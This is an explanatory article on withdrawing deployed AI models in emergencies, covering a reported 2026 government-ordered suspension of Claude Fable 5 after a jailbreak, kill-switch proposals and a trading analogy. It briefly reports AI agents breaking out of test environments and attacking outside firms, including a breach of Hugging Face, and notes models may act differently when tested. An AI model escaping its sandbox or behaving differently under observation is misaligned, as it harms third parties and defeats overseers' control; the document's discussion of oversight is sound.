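# Emergency withdrawal of a deployed AI model: safety, disruption and staged shutdown

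## What withdrawing a model involves

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and software that runs them on specialised chips in a data centre. Most leading developers keep the weights of their best models private. A user's question travels over the internet to a machine that holds a copy of the model, and the machine sends back an answer. Because the user has no copy of the model, whoever runs the machines can end the user's access.

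Withdrawing a model means removing all customer access to it when it is already in use. Sometimes a developer or a government has to consider doing this in a hurry, because the model turns out to be more dangerous than tests before release suggested. In two small precedents, Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, points out that neither had been around long enough for much else to depend on it. Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 under a US government order and restored it 19 days later. Fable 5 was also only three days old when it was withdrawn, but it was already running inside other companies' products. It therefore had dependants, meaning customers, services or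 software whose work stops or degrades when a model is withdrawn.

### How a model reaches its users

The most direct way to reach a model is through the developer's own apps, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's chat site Claude.ai and programming tool Claude Code. The developer fully controls these apps, so it can remove the model from the menu, and users pick another. It can do this while leaving the model available through every other route. For example, OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT fifteen days later but remain available to software developers.

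Those software developers use an application programming interface, or API. Their program sends a request over the internet, naming the model it wants, and gets text back. The model's developer can also cut off this access by making its servers reject requests for that model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's page of retirement rules and dates, a request to a retired Claude model produces a "not found" error. The customer's program may be running unattended when this happens, and its requests will keep failing until someone changes the model name, unless its programmers built in a fallback to another model, an older system or a manual process.

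A company may not be able to withdraw its own model from a cloud platform. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also sell access to models that other firms made. Anthropic itself operates some of these services, including Claude on Microsoft Foundry and the Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business), while the cloud company operates others, such as Amazon Bedrock. Amazon runs Bedrock's models in its own accounts, and AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that the model providers cannot access those accounts. Anthropic therefore has to ask Amazon to withdraw a model from Bedrock. It did so in June, when AWS's status notice, which survives in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), told customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. AWS (2026) had launched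 Fable 5 on Bedrock and the Claude Platform together, so both Amazon and Anthropic had to act to remove it from AWS.

Other firms build products on deployed models. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, lets users choose among models from several developers, and GitHub (2026) listed ten places where Fable 5 would be available, from code editors to a phone app. On June 12 GitHub suspended the model in all ten and left the other Claude models running. Copilot's users are GitHub's customers, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may find such second-order users hard to identify. This complicates any plan that relies on warning people. Even in an ordinary retirement, Anthropic emails only customers who are actively using the model on its own API, and tells those who use a cloud platform to look up the dates. Further down the chain, warnings depend on the firms in between. In *Anthropic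 Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, for example, the automation service Make told customers that workflows built on two older Claude models would fail the next time they ran.

Agents can use a model through any of these routes. An agent is software in which a model takes a series of actions with tools, such as editing files or sending messages, often without a person approving each one. The model may run in one place while the agent's files and tools are in another. For example, OpenAI's Agents API, released for public testing in September 2026, lets customers attach a workspace on their own infrastructure. Withdrawing the model from such an agent would remove the part that selects the next action. The model's developer could not shut down the workspace, which would remain along with any unfinished work.

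### What stays on

When a developer withdraws one model, its other models keep working, and they are the obvious fallback for many who relied on the withdrawn one. Stored data also remains. As GitHub told its customers, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 prompts and responses for up to 30 days to help it detect misuse. After a withdrawal, those records are the natural place to look for harm already done.

A withdrawn model's weights also remain. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models long term, and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Some customers may keep their access. OpenAI invites them to ask about dedicated capacity that can keep a model running after its shutdown date. O'Brien and colleagues treat removing a model from the market, cutting the power to its machines, and destroying it as three separate acts.

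Withdrawal protects against what customers might do with a model and what the model might do while working for them. It does nothing about a thief who copies the weights, and little about a model that misbehaves when its developer uses it internally, but the developer can reverse a withdrawal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the model would return to the company's own apps and API on July 1, and to the big cloud platforms "as quickly as possible" after that.

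### Holding back, restricting, withdrawing, retiring

People say that a company has "pulled" a model when it has done any of several different things. It may have never released the model to the general public, so nobody built anything on it. Anthropic has held back Claude Mythos 5 in this way. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without the safety filters, and only a small group of organisations has access to it.

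Restriction means removing some uses, users or abilities of a model while the rest stays available. O'Brien and colleagues describe measures ranging from blocking individual users to capping the number of requests. Fable 5 came back in July with a new restriction. An added filter blocks requests that look like a certain kind of cybersecurity work, and the system then notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

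Retirement is the planned end of access to a model, usually for commercial reasons. Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones. Retirement and withdrawal look the same to customers because requests fail in both cases. They differ in the reason and in the notice, which is the time between telling dependants that access will end and ending it.

These categories overlap. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it let business and education customers keep using the model in their custom assistants until April 3, seven weeks longer than everyone else, so for a while the retirement resembled a restriction. The June order against Fable 5 was a restriction that became a withdrawal. It barred only foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company shut out all users.

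### The normal pace of retirement

Retirement schedules provide a baseline for judging an emergency withdrawal. The table compares the current policies of OpenAI and Anthropic with those of two cloud platforms, taken from AWS's *Model lifecycle* and Microsoft's published rules for Foundry.

| Company | Normal notice | Exception for emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (API) | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Faster if "safety or compliance concerns" require it |
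| Anthropic | At least 60 days | None stated |
| AWS (Bedrock, models launched since September 7, 2026) | 6 months for most models, 45 days for the others | None stated, except that GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms |
| Microsoft (Foundry) | At least 60 days, with a retirement date normally fixed at launch, 18 months ahead | "Emergency retirement with shortened notice" for security or compliance problems |

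Customers need time to switch because a replacement model may answer differently, run more slowly or cost more. OpenAI advises customers to test both models on typical requests and compare the results before switching. Microsoft aims to have the replacement ready for testing about 90 days before the old model is withdrawn.

Ordinary retirement also happens in steps, though they weren't designed with danger in mind. Google Cloud blocks new users from a model a month before retiring it. On Bedrock, new customers lose access when the notice period begins, and existing customers may lose it if they don't use the model for 15 days. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched before September 2026, the price may also rise for remaining customers after at least three months.

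Each layer also has its own retirement schedule. GitHub (2026) removed Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Copilot on September 1, about a month after announcing the removal. Anthropic retired the model from the platforms it operates on November 30, with 61 days' notice. AWS will keep it running on Bedrock until April 8, 2027. These dates span seven months, but in an emergency all three companies would have to withdraw the model on the same day.

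Providers do not always give as much notice as their policies promise. Anthropic's five retirement notices of 2026 each gave between 60 and 62 days, barely more than it had promised. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API, although its own policy seems to require six. By the end of the month, a complaint about a shutdown "without required notice" had appeared on the OpenAI developer forum. AWS gave about five weeks' notice for Claude 3 Haiku in several regions, against a stated minimum of six months. A business that plans around the published notice period may therefore have less time than it expects, even in a routine retirement.

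Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's policy sets a minimum notice period for emergency withdrawals or an order in which customers would lose access. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* still promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in safety cases, but the current version omits that sentence. The one large emergency withdrawal so far took a few hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that users had lost the model by about 10 p.m. Sixty days is about 300 times as long, and those few hours were Anthropic's time to comply with the order, not notice to its customers.

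### Why nobody can withdraw an open-weight model

The discussion so far applies only to models that someone can shut off, which excludes open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download a copy and run it with no further contact with the developer. The developer can take the file off its website, and a cloud company can drop the model from its catalogue, but copies already downloaded will keep working, and their owners can make more. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework for this reason, calling restrictions on them "largely unenforceable".

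Removing an open-weight model from one platform does not remove copies held elsewhere. AWS will remove DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, from Bedrock on March 30, 2027, but this ends only one way of renting the model. AWS also publishes instructions for organisations that want to block their staff from using DeepSeek models. It warns that the blocks do not apply to models that customers import themselves or run directly on rented machines. Those copies are on Amazon's own hardware, so Amazon could presumably switch off the machines, but it would first have to know what was running on them.

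A closed model can end up in the same position if someone leaks or steals its weights. O'Brien and colleagues therefore urge developers to keep control over access and to take care when business partners also hold the weights.

### How much notice, for whom, at what risk

The companies that control access to a closed model can shut it off, even if there are several of them. They have to decide when to cut off access, in what order, and how much notice to give. An hour of notice lets users who depend on the model save their work and move to a fallback, but it also gives anyone misusing the model another hour to continue. The amount of notice can vary by user, since a hospital that has used the model for a year and an anonymous account opened yesterday pose different risks to others and have different amounts to lose.

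There are three competing approaches to withdrawing a model. The first is to withdraw it from everyone at once, because the harm may be severe and a warning would also reach the people who would cause it. The second is to restrict only the dangerous use and keep the model running for everyone else. The third is a staged shutdown, in which different groups lose access at different times according to a plan. Financial regulators similarly expect banks to plan how they would leave a supplier they cannot easily do without.

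## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. On the same day it offered the less filtered Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix software flaws. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 passed requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

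Anthropic had given users access in stages. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Glasswing began in April with 12 US technology and financial firms, which used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then added about 40 US software companies. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had also told the government Fable 5's launch date several times, and that the government did not object.

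### The order

The trouble began when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also sells its models. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

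On Friday the administration tried to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, and the two sides disagree about how that went. An official told Axios that the talks started early in the day and went on for hours. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico account in which the administration's side calls export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had not been told earlier of a national security threat. The accounts may differ partly because of who took part in the calls. In Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a person close to the company says that officials first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon and were speaking to him within 75 minutes. In the meantime Anthropic had offered them other senior leaders.

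The order came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told Anthropic that "until further notice" it would need a licence before exporting or transferring the models to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). He also warned of criminal and civil penalties. Under US export rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*), and releasing controlled technology to such a person can count as an export even inside the country. Lawyers disagree about whether that rule covers people who only use a model over the internet.

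To block only the users the order covered, Anthropic would have had to sort users by location and nationality. It had some experience with location, since it already barred access from China. But it could not check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. Checking business customers' addresses would not have solved the problem, because a company in Ohio may well employ engineers from India. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

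The administration seems to have wanted a full withdrawal and to have used a rule about foreigners to get one. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites an unnamed US official, who said that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The official was speaking after the dispute had ended and had some reason to present the outcome as deliberate. But a source on Anthropic's side had already told Axios, in a story dated June 13, that before sending any letter the government had demanded the removal of both models.

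All of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available. Most of Fable 5's customers had presumably been using one of these, or a competitor's model, the week before.

### The 90-minute deadline

An Anthropic source told Axios, in a story published on June 13, that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The letter arrived more than four hours later. Herrera and Nolan also place the deadline before the export controls. The Decoder, a technology news site, later gave a different, widely repeated version in which Anthropic had 90 minutes to obey the letter.

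The timing fits this version better. Ninety minutes from 1 p.m. ended at 2:30, when both models were still on, and the letter came nearly three hours later. If the 90 minutes had started with the letter, they would have ended shortly before 7 p.m. Users lost Fable 5 at about 10 p.m., so Anthropic would have missed the deadline by about three hours while facing criminal penalties. Lutnick's published sentence also includes no grace period.

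The deadline was therefore probably real, though the reports of it seem to come only from Anthropic's side. It was part of a demand made by telephone, which the company did not meet.

If the source is right, Anthropic knew by 1 p.m. at the latest that the government wanted both models taken offline, but they stayed available for another nine hours. This affects how much notice customers could have had. The company spent at least some of that time arguing that the jailbreak was minor. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it announced the withdrawal only late on Friday, when it was already disabling access. A company that still hopes to talk the government out of an order has little reason to alarm its customers. For customers to get any warning in such a case, someone has to decide beforehand what triggers it.

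### What customers said

Anthropic complained that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure presumably counts everyone who could have chosen Fable 5, whether or not they relied on it. But AWS had advertised the model for professional tasks in finance, law, marketing, sales and engineering.

Computer security specialists were among the most vocal critics. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test ways to defend themselves. Gloster argued that they had limited time to do this before attackers made full use of similar models. Gloster also expected a ban on foreign nationals to split security teams, which recruit worldwide, and to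 push some of them towards less visible workarounds. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, saw no clear need to restrict Mythos yet, but thought a later model might do enough harm to justify restrictions.

The people Bloomberg Government quoted regretted losing time and a tool that many companies were still trying out. None of them described a system that had stopped working. How far the withdrawal set them back is also uncertain. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which should have included Mythos Preview, the model Glasswing members had used before Mythos 5, but customers and reporters spoke as if Mythos were gone altogether.

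On Sunday, June 14, security leaders asked the administration to lift the restrictions in an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. Bloomberg Government counted more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives among the signatories, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the total at nearly 150 by June 16. The signatories said the restrictions had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they also argued that other leading models had the same weakness. Stamos feared a precedent under which American models could not do any defensive security research.

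The signatories objected to the withdrawal itself and would presumably have objected to a slower one, so their letter is more relevant to whether the government should have acted than to how much notice it should have given. The letter also represents the views of people who defend computer systems for a living and had the most to gain from keeping the models.

Some observers were less sympathetic to Anthropic. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the jailbreak seriously and either fixing it or pausing access. If that is right, a brief voluntary pause might have spared customers the 19-day withdrawal.

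### Allied governments

The order treated users in Britain, Canada and France like users anywhere else outside the United States. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said the country's hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. But the model had launched only three days earlier, so most of these users were probably still just trying it out.

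Ministers talked mainly about dependence. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, said that the most capable models now help decide who wins wars, and that national security had come to depend on a country's own AI capability. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models" and said that it is never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive* reports that the European Commission was still examining what the order meant for the EU, according to its spokesperson Thomas Regnier.

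Politicians outside government went further. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and pointed out that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government can switch off overnight. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, wanted the EU to pool its computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore.

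Much of this argument predated the withdrawal. The Commission had published a plan for technological independence on June 3, nine days before the order. One of its aims was to triple the EU's data centre capacity over five to seven years, too late to provide a fallback in June. But the withdrawal made the risk vivid. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that dependence on the United States was "something that we have always known, but never really felt".

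### The return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended in an impasse by Tuesday. Both models were still off on the evening of June 18, although some accounts say that access returned that day. An Anthropic executive told reporters in Seoul on June 18 that the models would be available again "in the coming days", and Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. The mistaken date may come from reading these statements as news that access had returned.

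According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already resolved the problem. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged its changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more. The heads of the various agencies then gave their approval one by one. Users got the models back in this order:

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
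| June 12 | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| June 26 | Government approves access for a list of US organisations | Still off |
| June 30 | Export controls end | Export controls end |
| July 1 | Available to approved organisations; talks continue on other Glasswing members | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own apps and API |
| After July 1 | Wider access still under discussion | Due back on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds |

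Lutnick gave the June 26 approval in a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

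The version without cybersecurity filters came back before the filtered one because the government had approved the organisations that would use it. The general public had to wait for Fable 5's new filter, and cloud customers waited longer. Glasswing members outside the approved group, including those abroad, had some of the longest waits, and Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government on June 30.

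### Nationality and lists

Both of Lutnick's letters separated permitted users from everyone else. The June 12 letter did this by location and nationality, and Americans at home lost the models along with the foreigners it covered. The June 26 letter used a list of permitted organisations instead. Anthropic could apply the list because it already dealt with these organisations individually and did not have to find out which of their employees were foreign. An order meant to spare some users has to identify them by information the provider already has.

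The withdrawal might have been staged in the same way as the return. As Bove points out, the return followed the pattern of the original release, in which selected organisations got access first and the public later. A staged shutdown would reverse that order, with the public losing Fable 5 first and vetted organisations losing Mythos 5 later or not at all. The means to do this already existed. The administration had approved the list of 111 organisations some weeks earlier. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that, around the same time, the government had asked the company to end one telecommunications firm's access to Mythos, and that Anthropic had quickly done so.

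Exempting those organisations would not have made the reported jailbreak more dangerous either. The fear was that a jailbreak would give Fable 5's users the hacking abilities that its filters blocked, but Glasswing members already had those abilities, with the government's knowledge.

But the government was also worried about the list of organisations approved to use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the list and told officials only afterwards. Officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Officials who had lost confidence in Anthropic's list were unlikely to use it on June 12 to decide who could keep the model. They accepted a list two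 weeks later, after they had settled the names themselves. A developer that wants some customers to keep access in an emergency would have to agree their names with the government in advance and not add others on its own.

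## The case for shutting a model off at once

The argument for shutting a model off at once is that officials can reverse a shutdown but may not be able to reverse the harm caused by waiting. Anthropic could turn Fable 5 back on after withdrawing it, and officials who shut down a model that was safe after all can admit the mistake and restore it. If they wait, and the model helps someone build a biological weapon in the meantime, nobody can recall the virus once it has begun to spread.

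The sizes of the two losses also matter. Let C be the extra cost of cutting everyone off without notice instead of in steps. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, and p the chance that the catastrophe happens during the notice period and that an immediate cut would have prevented it. On average, cutting at once is better when p × L is larger than C, that is, when p is larger than C/L. Suppose a sudden withdrawal costs those who depend on the model $1 billion more than a staged one, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An immediate cut is then worthwhile if p is above one in a thousand. If the worst possible loss is only $100 million, C/L is 10, and no probability is high enough to justify the cut. The case for cutting at once is therefore much stronger for catastrophes than for ordinary harms, even certain ones.

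This argument can also justify too much. Some people would put no limit on L if the catastrophe were human extinction, and then the slightest suspicion would be enough to justify switching off any model, including one that hospitals rely on. Anyone who puts no limit on L therefore needs a further condition, most naturally evidence of imminent danger.

The other argument for shutting a model off at once is that an agent can take many actions while officials arrange a meeting. Even with senior people on both sides giving it their full attention, the withdrawal of Fable 5 took about nine hours from the government's reported demand. Ordinary procedures are much slower. California currently gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so a process that starts with such a report may start two weeks late.

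Advance notice can also make the danger worse. A developer that announces a model will go offline tomorrow because of a jailbreak tells everyone that the jailbreak exists and that they have a day to find it. Anyone already using it has a reason to hurry. Shutting the model off at once for everyone avoids this, and it does not require the developer to know which users are dangerous. The developer may not know that in the first hours of an incident, so any exemption it grants then is partly a guess.

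### California's emergency power

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. He returned to the idea in September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside companies. He ordered two state agencies to recommend new rules by November 16, including a way to require a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). The order, N-9-26, led to the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the fullest official statement of the case for immediate shutdown. The state's Government Operations Agency developed the report with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and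 regulation at Johns Hopkins University.

The report recommends giving the state a power to shut down an AI system in an emergency, but only if the danger is imminent and the company behind the system "cannot or will not contain it" (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Requiring imminence adds a limit that the bare argument lacks. The second condition lets the company, which knows its own system best and may have a narrower remedy, avoid an order by containing the danger promptly. The word "cannot" is as important as "will not" because a company may cooperate fully and still have lost control.

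An order would take effect immediately and a court would review it afterwards, so a company could not keep a dangerous model running for months by filing a lawsuit.

The report also describes several layers at which the state could intervene, rather than a single switch: the computing power a system runs on, the agents it operates, access to it inside the company, and its deployment to customers. Ending deployment is a withdrawal in the ordinary sense. The other layers deal with dangers that a withdrawal would not address, including the incidents that prompted Newsom's order. Those attacks began in the companies' own tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the model involved had not been released. It had no customers to cut off, so stopping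 the attack would have meant halting the agents or taking away their computers.

Shutting a model off in layers could also help those who depend on it. If the model caused trouble only when acting as an agent, the state might stop its agents and let it keep answering questions. This restriction would be much less disruptive than a withdrawal.

An order to shut a model off at once works only if the company can carry it out. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint from the news site CalMatters, lists a recommendation that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut them down in an emergency. Another recommendation would cut the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even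 stronger* (2026), adds that companies would need "verified risk-containment protocols". A convincing demonstration would have to include the cloud platforms, because Anthropic can only ask Amazon to remove a model from Bedrock.

The authors did not apply the argument from irreversibility to every case. They also recommended a power to cap the use of AI to build more advanced AI, but advised the state not to impose a cap yet. AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign, objects that "by the time the danger is clear it may be too late", which is the same reasoning that supports an instant shutdown. The authors evidently thought that, for research, the state could wait for evidence of a material risk.

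None of the recommendations is law. On November 23 Newsom asked legislators to pass them within 30 days, before he leaves office. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". Senators introduced a package of bills when the legislature returned on December 7. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the package would ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and temporarily ban self-improving systems. Another bill, from Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker, would limit how much of their computing power the five fastest-moving labs could devote to self-improvement, according to Focal News's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). That bill therefore concerns future models more than those already in use.

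### The federal bill

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917. According to Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

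Under the House bill, the department could act only after a "covered incident". This includes a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

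According to PRIA, a service that summarises legislation, an order could require the company to stop running the model, end access to it, suspend accounts or shut the technology down altogether. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and usage records, which would keep the shutdown reversible and let investigators work out what happened. It would have to notify affected users "when practicable", so an order could take effect without notice.

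California's test of imminent danger would allow officials to act before anyone is hurt. The federal bill mostly requires that harm has already occurred, except when a developer loses control of a system. The jailbreak that led to the June order would probably not have qualified under the bill, since it was a research finding. The Hugging Face breach probably would not have qualified either, because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, as Broadband Breakfast points out.

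The bill's rules on which systems it covers leave another gap. Training must have cost more than $100 million in computing, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Fable 5 was too new in June to have met the revenue requirement, so it seems the bill would not have covered it unless the department treated it as part of an older Claude system. Instant shutdown makes most sense for new models, because their dangers are least known and they have the fewest dependants.

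The bill is still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January.

### The kill switch in financial trading

Financial regulators already require an instant stop for programs that send orders to stock exchanges far faster than a person could check them. Under the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, every trading firm that uses such programs must have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. Unexecuted orders are offers to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted, so trades that have already gone through are not reversed.

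The EU kill function can cancel the orders of one faulty program and leave the rest, because the firm must know which program, trader or client is behind each order. Exchanges must also have a kill function, and can use it, for example, to cancel a firm's orders after a regulator suspends the firm.

In the United States, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers to run automatic checks on each order before it reaches an exchange. They must block orders that look like mistakes or that would take the firm or a customer past a preset limit. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch, but a firm that reaches its limit should stop trading without anyone having to decide to stop it.

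Knight Capital, a large American broker, lacked those checks when it prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician copied the new software to seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders but missed the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched that code on. The old code was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the counting function elsewhere in 2005, so the code no longer stopped at that point.

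Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had not designed those messages as alerts. When trading began, the eighth server responded to ordinary customer orders by repeatedly sending out new ones. Over about 45 minutes, while trying to handle 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the fault continued. Within days Knight needed a rescue from outside investors, and before the end of the year a rival had agreed to buy it.

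Knight's attempt to fix the problem while the faulty server was still running especially supports the case for stopping everything. Staff removed the new software from the seven servers on which it was working properly. Those servers then began to run the old code as well, and the losses grew. The staff were looking for a precise remedy under pressure and had misunderstood the fault, but they could have turned off all eight servers without understanding it.

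Knight needed to stop the program itself, or to have a limit that stopped it automatically. Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough, because most of the damage came from orders that were executed almost at once, and the server kept producing more. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected that limit to the system sending the orders.

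### How far the comparison holds

A trading firm that uses its kill switch stops mainly its own business. It also bears most of the loss if it waits too long, as Knight did, so the people who control the switch have good reason to use it. A developer that withdraws a model stops other people's work, much of which it cannot see. The EU rule also covers orders that a firm sends for its clients, but those clients can usually use another broker, as Knight told its clients to do on the morning of its failure. A business that has built and tested its software around one model may find it harder to change models that quickly.

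A cancelled order on an exchange also leaves little behind, because nobody has bought or sold anything. But an agent stopped halfway through a task may already have changed some files and not others.

Perhaps the most important difference is in deciding when to stop. Knight's limit was a dollar amount that a computer could have compared with the firm's position thousands of times a second, but nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous a model is. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds "no clear thresholds" for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It adds that models may behave differently in tests than in use, so even careful testing before release may not establish those thresholds. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it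 dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

The American proposals deal with this in opposite ways. A threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in damage is easy to recognise, but it is met only after the harm has happened. California's "imminent danger" standard allows earlier action but depends on someone's judgement. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, criticises that dependence on judgement, both in California's standard and in a similar one in the SAFE AI Act, another federal proposal. It recommends that companies write down in advance the observable events that would lead them to act, such as a model operating outside its test environment, and name the person who decides. That seems right, but a list will miss dangers that nobody foresaw, and the argument for an immediate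 shutdown is strongest for those, so some room for judgement probably has to remain.

Good judgement would then depend on good evidence. California's panel wants the state to license outside auditors and consider assigning them to companies, because auditors who rely on the labs for work may be reluctant to upset those companies. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that another California bill, the Assure Act, would place independent safety auditors inside the major companies. Auditors already inside could give officials a second opinion within hours, about as long as this kind of emergency allows.

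### Review after the shutdown

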